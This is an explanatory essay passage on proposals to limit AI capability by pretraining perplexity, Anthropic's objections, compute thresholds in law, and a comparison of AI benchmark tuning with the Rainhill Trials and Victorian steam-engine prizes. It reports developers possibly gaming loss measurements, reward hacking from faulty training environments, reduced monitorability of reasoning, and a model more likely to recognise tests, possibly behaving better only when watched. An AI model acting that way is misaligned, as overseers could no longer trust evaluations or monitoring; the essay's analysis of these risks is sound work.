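OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually followed. If a text has n tokens, and the model gave them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

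loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Because lower perplexity means better prediction, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

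Developers measure pretraining loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage.

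OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. The difference compounds with each token, so over 100 tokens a model with a loss of 0.76 would give the actual text billions of times as much probability as GPT-3.5 did.

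### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses on 22 November. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a definite milestone.

Eight days later the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the "closest approximation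 of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the statement as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

Pretraining loss is useful for this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number and saturates more slowly than most benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and a sharp fall may be a sign of abilities that nobody has tested yet.

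Pachocki also had a safety reason to watch pretraining in particular. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote in September that better pretraining was making models much smarter even without written reasoning. Reading the chain of thought would then reveal less about how a model reached its answer.

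The published losses also show how quickly models could reach a fixed limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current best model's loss at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. The trend is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports a concern that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it.

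### What pretraining loss leaves out

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He praised Pachocki for publishing the losses and released Anthropic's own, but argued that pretraining loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first was that it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared the losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on his post, gives these figures.

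| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Each company measured loss on its own code, so OpenAI's loss figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's. The index scores are not strictly comparable either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up but tested OpenAI's models in their publicly available form.

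Comparisons within one company are more informative. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. The index rose by 49 points from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, and 22 of those points came between GPT-4o and o3, when the loss hardly changed.

The index is built from benchmarks, so practice on similar tasks may account for some of those 22 points, but probably not most of them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in mathematics and software work, although it mainly argues that the method is inefficient.

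Over longer periods, capability has risen as loss has fallen, but the same drop in loss has not always come with the same gain in capability. When OpenAI's loss began falling several times faster in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the capability index. A regulator could not choose a loss and know in advance what a model with that loss would be able to do.

### How a developer could make its loss look worse

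Kaplan's second objection was that developers could worsen their measured loss at almost no cost. They could change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on an objective other than next-token prediction, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. According to Kaplan, each of these could raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss, so the developer would lose no sales. To get a low score on a broad capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, and auditors could catch misreporting more easily.

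*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a limit based on perplexity could be gamed. A model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss subtler ones.

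Even an honest change to how text is split into tokens can alter a model's perplexity. Suppose a model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. If the passage is split into six tokens, the perplexity is 4, because 4⁶ is 4,096. If it is split into four longer tokens, the perplexity is 8, though the model predicts the passage equally well. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's curve does not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Averaging the loss over characters instead of tokens would remove this particular problem.

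Larsen and his co-authors think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set for all companies. They would also have auditors read the training code and data, and give a suspect model extra training to bring out any abilities its developer had hidden. Deciding what counts as cheating would be harder, since a company might have good technical reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at once.

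### Why a limit might favour reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection was that developers would respond by shifting their efforts to reinforcement learning. A company that wants a more capable model can put its computing power and researchers' time into pretraining, reinforcement learning or both. If a limit rules out further gains from pretraining, additional chips and researchers will be more useful in reinforcement learning. The company could start with a smaller, cheaper pretrained model that met the limit and train it much harder in the reinforcement learning stage. It could even move some next-token prediction into that stage, after the official measurement.

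Kaplan thinks this route may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic rewards. If a reward is faulty, the model can learn to earn reward without doing what its developers intended, and more training strengthens the habit. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to faulty environments.

He also offered evidence that stronger pretraining helps. Four Claude models went through the later stages of training as one group, and Anthropic then ran an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. Scores, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

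Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison suggests that a stronger pretrained model behaves better after similar later training, but Anthropic did not vary the amount of reinforcement learning, which the limit would change.

There is better evidence that companies would shift their effort, because they have done it before. When larger pretraining runs brought smaller gains, developers turned to reinforcement learning and produced o1 and o3. No rule made them do so, but the alternative was available and they took it quickly.

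Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning could take developers if pretraining were limited. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of spending computing power. A gain that took 100 times more computing power while a model answered questions typically took 10,000 times more in reinforcement learning. Developers could make increases that large only because they had started from very little, and Ord expected such increases to become impractical soon. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems despite the limit. If Ord is right, a limit on pretraining would slow progress considerably, even though developers would try to get round it.

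Companies could also use the time under a limit to find better training methods, a point from Anthropic that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) repeats. Capability could then jump if the limit were lifted or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues share this worry but still support a perplexity limit with an independent referee. They argue that even a temporary delay gives people time to improve safeguards, and that developers could amend the standard as its faults appeared.

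The strongest argument for limiting pretraining anyway is Pachocki's point that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that monitor them to improve too. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add three measures: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

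OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Kaplan by 7 December, when *MIT Technology Review* ran an interview in which Pachocki again called for a stopping point. He had already listed progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the weaknesses of his proposal in his November essay. In September, he had also written that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce safety standards.

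### Training-compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers already use a different proxy for capability, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10²⁶.

A developer may cross these compute thresholds but then takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Shifting work from pretraining to reinforcement learning is a less useful way to avoid them, because California's law, for example, counts the computing used in both stages.

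A more efficient training method keeps a model under the threshold. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. They included some of the most capable models of their time. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that such laws assume more capable AI comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

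There seems to be no documented case of a developer choosing a smaller training run to avoid a legal threshold. Companies have commercial reasons to economise. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, they use a lot of computing power on experiments to find the best training methods before committing to a long and costly run. Anthropic has also asked lawmakers since June 2026 to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵, which would be an odd request from a company trying to stay below the existing one. But avoidance would be hard to detect from the size of a training run alone, since a company that only wanted to save money would also train a smaller model.

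## Where the two cases match and where they do not

The Rainhill Trials and AI benchmarks share several features, but they differ in ways that affect how much a builder can gain by tuning.

| Feature | Rainhill | AI benchmarks | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the numbers or questions came from | Several figures match Walker's model engine | Often material that was easy to collect | Partial |
| Pass mark or ceiling | *Rocket* could pull far more than its assigned load | Leading models reach the top of many tests | Close |
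| Thresholds | *Sans Pareil*'s listed weight was 1½ cwt below one | Laws set them for training compute, with no documented case of avoidance | Weak |
| Late changes to the rules | The judges issued the procedure after the trials began | Test makers remove faulty tasks or revise the scoring | Partial |
| General improvement alongside tuning | A better boiler, and paint to make the engine look light | Better mathematics, and special code for "the benchmark case" | Close |
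| Repetition | One contest lasting nine days | Thousands of evaluations over several years | None |
| Likeness to the job | Hauling a train | Answering sampled questions | Weak |
| Memorising the test | Impossible for an engine | A known problem | None |
| Who ran the test | The buyer | Usually researchers, developers or ranking companies | Weak |
| Inspection | A few visible parts | Billions of learned values | None |
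| Awareness of the test | Builders and crew only | Developers, and sometimes the model | None |

### Where the cases match

Ten miles an hour was an ambitious minimum speed in 1829, but the small loads hid differences between strong and weak engines. A benchmark also hides differences between the leading models once they answer nearly every question correctly. The directors had fixed the load before they saw the engines, whereas AI tests usually start hard and become easy as models improve, so test makers can anticipate the problem and prepare a replacement.

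The railway had a better basis for its numbers than many benchmark makers have. Walker's calculation underrated locomotives, but it started from the traffic the line was expected to carry, whereas ImageNet's creators started with photographs from the web.

The thresholds are a weaker match. Builders at Rainhill had a clear reason to stay below four and a half tons, but nobody has shown that AI developers keep training runs small to stay below a legal threshold.

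The judges announced the 70-mile run only after the builders had finished their engines, so it served partly as a held-out test. When AI test makers change the rules late, they are more often fixing mistakes, which is closer to what the judges did when they recalculated *Novelty*'s load.

In both cases, builders made general improvements and tuned for the test at the same time. Someone who wants to win has no reason to separate the two, since both improve the result. A buyer, however, would benefit from knowing how much each contributed.

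### What an engine could not memorise

A language model can do much better on a test question if it was trained on that question, and the gain can be hard to detect. An engine doesn't benefit in this way from having run along a stretch of track before. The crew may learn where to slow down, but the train weighs as much as it did the first time.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models guessed it. Knowing the subject would rarely reveal which wrong answer a test writer had chosen, so the models had probably seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable for every type of contamination. This evidence does not depend on their wider claim that general AI is impossible.

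Builders at Rainhill could exploit only their advance knowledge of the trial conditions, as Stephenson may have done by giving Rocket only one driven axle. But he still had to build an engine that could haul its load for 70 miles.

The builders at Rainhill also had few chances to learn from results. Stephenson tried *Rocket* at Killingworth about a month before the contest, and the official run took most of a day. AI developers can run a benchmark thousands of times and use each result to guide the next change. In Gallego's study, 10 to 15 rounds of feedback were enough to produce programs tuned to the measured settings.

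The engines at Rainhill did a sample of their future work, hauling stones instead of cotton. The course left out hills, but engineers could calculate part of their effect. If they knew an engine's weight, grip and pull on level track, they could estimate how much it could pull up a slope of 1 in 96, because gravity adds the same resistance per ton to every train there.

AI researchers have no such formula for predicting the quality of a software repair from a score on exam questions. They rely on statistics, and Landgrebe and Smith point out that statistics can support a prediction only if the later tasks come from the same distribution as the test, with the same kinds of task in the same proportions.

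### The buyer and the machine

The Liverpool and Manchester company wrote the rules, ran the trials and then used the engines. If the rules led it to choose a poor engine, its own railway would suffer. It could also change its requirements without asking anyone, as it did when it bought *Northumbrian*, which the contest rules would have excluded.

With AI benchmarks, researchers usually write the tests, developers report the scores, and customers with many kinds of work choose among the models. METR's study of AI-written code was closer to the railway's position, because the software's maintainers decided whether they would accept the changes.

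Human judges can also withhold approval from a machine that has done what they asked. Commercial Motor reports that every type of tractor completed its tasks at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's 1910 trials, and that the judges called the steam engines satisfactory "as far as merely doing the test work is concerned". But they could not recognise in any of them the general-purpose tractor they had hoped for. A benchmark that reports only a percentage cannot convey such a judgement.

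Rastrick could measure *Rocket*'s boiler and count its tubes, so engineers could say which parts were there to meet the rules and which would improve any engine. A large AI model consists mainly of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can sort them this way.

AI researchers have one advantage over Stephenson. They can copy a model exactly, train the copies on different data and compare the results, as Singh and colleagues did with questions from Chatbot Arena. Stephenson could not cheaply build a second *Rocket* with all its wheels driven to find out how much performance he had lost by driving only one axle.

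### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when someone is testing them. In the audit of four Claude models that Kaplan reported in December 2026, Fable 5.2 had the best result and was also the most likely to recognise that it was in a test. It may behave better than the others in general, or only when it detects a test.

A locomotive cannot recognise that it is being tested, but its crew can. The men who fixed down *Lancashire Witch*'s safety valve knew that they were taking part in an experiment. To prevent this at Rainhill, the directors required a valve out of the driver's reach. AI test makers have no equally simple remedy. Keeping the questions secret may not help, since a model could recognise a question as part of a test without having seen it before.

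The effect of a model recognising a test depends on what the test measures. A model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems. Recognising an honesty test may be enough to do well on it, if the model is more honest when it thinks people are watching.

Researchers can check whether awareness of testing changes a model's behaviour by comparing how it behaves in monitored and unmonitored conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that claims about this awareness need to state the exact conditions, number of cases and scoring method. A comparison of four models is too small to show how much awareness changed the audit results.

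### A simple model of a score

A score can be treated as the sum of two parts:

score = general ability + test-specific gain.

General ability is the score a machine would get on a new test of the same kind of work. Test-specific gain is whatever it adds on this test alone. For two machines, it follows that

difference in ability = difference in score − difference in test-specific gain.

The winner is the better choice if its lead in score is larger than its advantage in test-specific gain. The numbers below are invented.

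| Situation | Winner (ability + gain = score) | Runner-up (ability + gain = score) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tuning | 70 + 8 = 78 | 64 + 8 = 72 | Winner, by 6 |
| More tuning, large lead | 70 + 12 = 82 | 66 + 4 = 70 | Winner, by 4 |
| More tuning, small lead | 62 + 14 = 76 | 68 + 4 = 72 | Runner-up, by 6 |
| Tuning that reduced the winner's ability from 70 to 65 | 65 + 12 = 77 | 69 + 4 = 73 | Runner-up, by 4 |

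In the last row, the winning builder started with the better machine and made it worse to win. In the first row, both builders tuned their machines for the test, but the ranking is still correct. This may be what happened with ImageNet, where every model scored lower on a new test but the ranking stayed nearly the same.

The school mathematics problems of 2024 are a real example of the third row. Math-Shepherd scored 2.4 points higher than Claude 3 Opus on the public problems but 7 points lower on the private ones. If the private scores measure ability, Math-Shepherd was the weaker model, and its public lead came from a 9.4-point advantage in test-specific gain.

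Hardt makes the same distinction in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He warns that a worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test", and asks whether one would prefer the worse student who prepared more or the better student who prepared less.

Buyers rarely know the test-specific gains, but they can ask how widely those gains vary compared with ability. Suppose that entrants' abilities have a standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, of 6 points, and their test-specific gains one of 3. If both follow a bell curve and neither is related to the other, the chance that the higher scorer of two random entrants is also the abler is

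½ + arctan(6 ÷ 3) ÷ π = 0.85, or 85 per cent.

If weaker entrants catch up until the spread in ability is only 2 points, the chance falls to 69 per cent, even though nobody has tuned any harder. A test can therefore become a worse guide just because the entrants have become more alike. Researchers often ignore uncertainty when they compare close scores. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

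At Rainhill, *Rocket* burned far less coke than *Sans Pareil*, mostly because of its boiler. *Rocket*'s low weight and single driven axle cannot explain such a large difference.

The model leaves out luck, such as a bad casting or a run of favourable votes. It also treats ability as a single quantity, but a railway might value the same engine highly for passenger trains and much less for goods trains.

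### Steam engines built to win prizes

Rainhill was one contest with three serious entrants and one finisher. That is enough to show that a test with narrow rules can pick a good machine, but not how often this happens. Rainhill is also famous because locomotives succeeded, and historians have less reason to remember contests whose winners proved useless. A second case is more informative if its builders faced similar tests repeatedly.

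The Royal Agricultural Society of England, founded in 1838 to bring science to farming, tested farm machinery at its annual show. *The Royal Agricultural Society of England and agricultural progress 1838-1880* (Goddard, 1981) traces these trials through the Society's reports and the farming press. Portable steam engines, which farmers used for threshing and other work, attracted particular interest in the late 1840s.

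At York in 1848 the judges tested ten steam engines. The winner, made by Hornsby of Grantham, burned 7 lb of coal an hour for each horsepower and cost £225. A rival that cost £153 burned 23 lb. The winner's efficiency was a real advantage to a farmer, who at six horsepower would have used 960 lb less coal in a ten-hour day than with the rival.

But makers could also lower fuel use in ways that made their engines worse in other respects. The judges at Exeter in 1850 warned that an engine might win the "race" for economy even though it was too large and expensive for practical use. Farmers cared just as much about lightness and portability. The judges suggested limiting engines to six rated horsepower and a weight of 55 cwt.

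In 1855 William Fisher Hobbs, the senior steward for machinery at the Carlisle show, reported that the Society's conditions had led makers to build "engines only intended for winning the Society's prizes", as the Exeter judges had feared. People called these racing engines, and they needed very careful handling. Hobbs thought the rules gave too much weight to fuel and too little to general usefulness. He wanted longer trials on an ordinary farm.

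His report is good evidence because he helped run the trials and was criticising his own side. However, the passage Goddard quotes does not state how many racing engines there were or how badly they performed on farms.

Eighty-two makers also signed a protest that the prize system encouraged "ingenious peculiarities" instead of practical machines. Richard Garrett, a leading maker, estimated that he had spent £30,000 on the first 21 shows, including on staff who knew all the "dodges". He also claimed that some customers asked not to have a prize machine.

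The farming journalist John Chalmers Morton described a firm that altered an implement on the judges' advice. Yearly sales of the implement fell from 700 or 800 to no more than 50, and recovered only when the firm went back to the old design.

Supporters of the prizes suspected that the established firms wanted to keep newcomers out. Although Goddard finds some evidence of this motive, he also accepts that the prize system encouraged makers to build machines that could win prizes but were unsuited to practical work.

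The same trials also recorded large savings in fuel. According to judges quoted in a maker's catalogue on Paxman History, the best portable engine at the Society's 1872 trial in Cardiff used 2.79 lb of coal per horsepower-hour. At a later trial, a Davey, Paxman engine used 2.6 lb in a run of more than four hours. If the judges measured power the same way each time, the best engines' fuel use per horsepower-hour had fallen by more than 60 per cent since 1848.

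Expert crews and delicate construction may explain part of the fall in coal use, since judges still ranked engines by the work they did on a given weight of coal. But by 1870 buyers were also thinking more about fuel and repair bills, so makers had reasons outside the contest to save coal.

These trials resemble AI benchmarks more closely than Rainhill does. The Society tested similar machines repeatedly, ranked the engines largely by one number and left farmers to decide what to buy. Specialised engines appeared under those conditions. Repeating the trials may have been the cause, but the comparison can't establish this because the two contests also differed in their markets and machines.

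The Society never settled how much to tell makers in advance. In 1860 makers complained that its prize lists were too vague to show what kind of machine it wanted. At Hull in 1873 the judges scored ploughs on a points scale they had not announced, and Goddard thinks the scale influenced makers less as a result. Publishing the criteria guides builders towards useful features but also helps them tune for the test. The Rainhill directors announced the qualities they wanted but not the procedure, which was a workable compromise even if they had not planned it.

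### Whether Rainhill was simply a good test

The strongest objection to comparing *Rocket* with a tuned AI model is that Rainhill was a good test and nobody gamed it. The judges asked for about a day's haulage, and the only engine that completed it had the best boiler. *Rocket*'s builders did nothing wrong by supplying a light engine, because the railway had asked for one. On this view, the racing engines resemble AI systems tuned to a benchmark, but *Rocket* does not.

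Much of this is right. The many-tube boiler was useful at any load, and *Novelty* was later rebuilt with tubes, which supports this view. If gaming means deception, there was hardly any at Rainhill beyond the paint that made *Rocket* look lighter.

But a test also influences what people build, and this can happen without any dishonesty. Stephenson built a light engine because the rules tied the load to the engine's weight, and he criticised those loads after he won. Hobbs also blamed the Society's conditions, as well as the builders, for the racing engines.

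A defender of the trials could answer that this did the railway little harm, since the company might have started with small engines anyway. The evidence seems to favor that view. The rules affected *Rocket*'s design, but they did not lead the judges to the wrong winner, and the company soon moved to heavier engines.

The company could do that because it owned the railway and ordered the engines. Someone who chooses an AI model from a public ranking may find out just as quickly that it is unsuitable, but usually cannot change the test the next developer will aim at.
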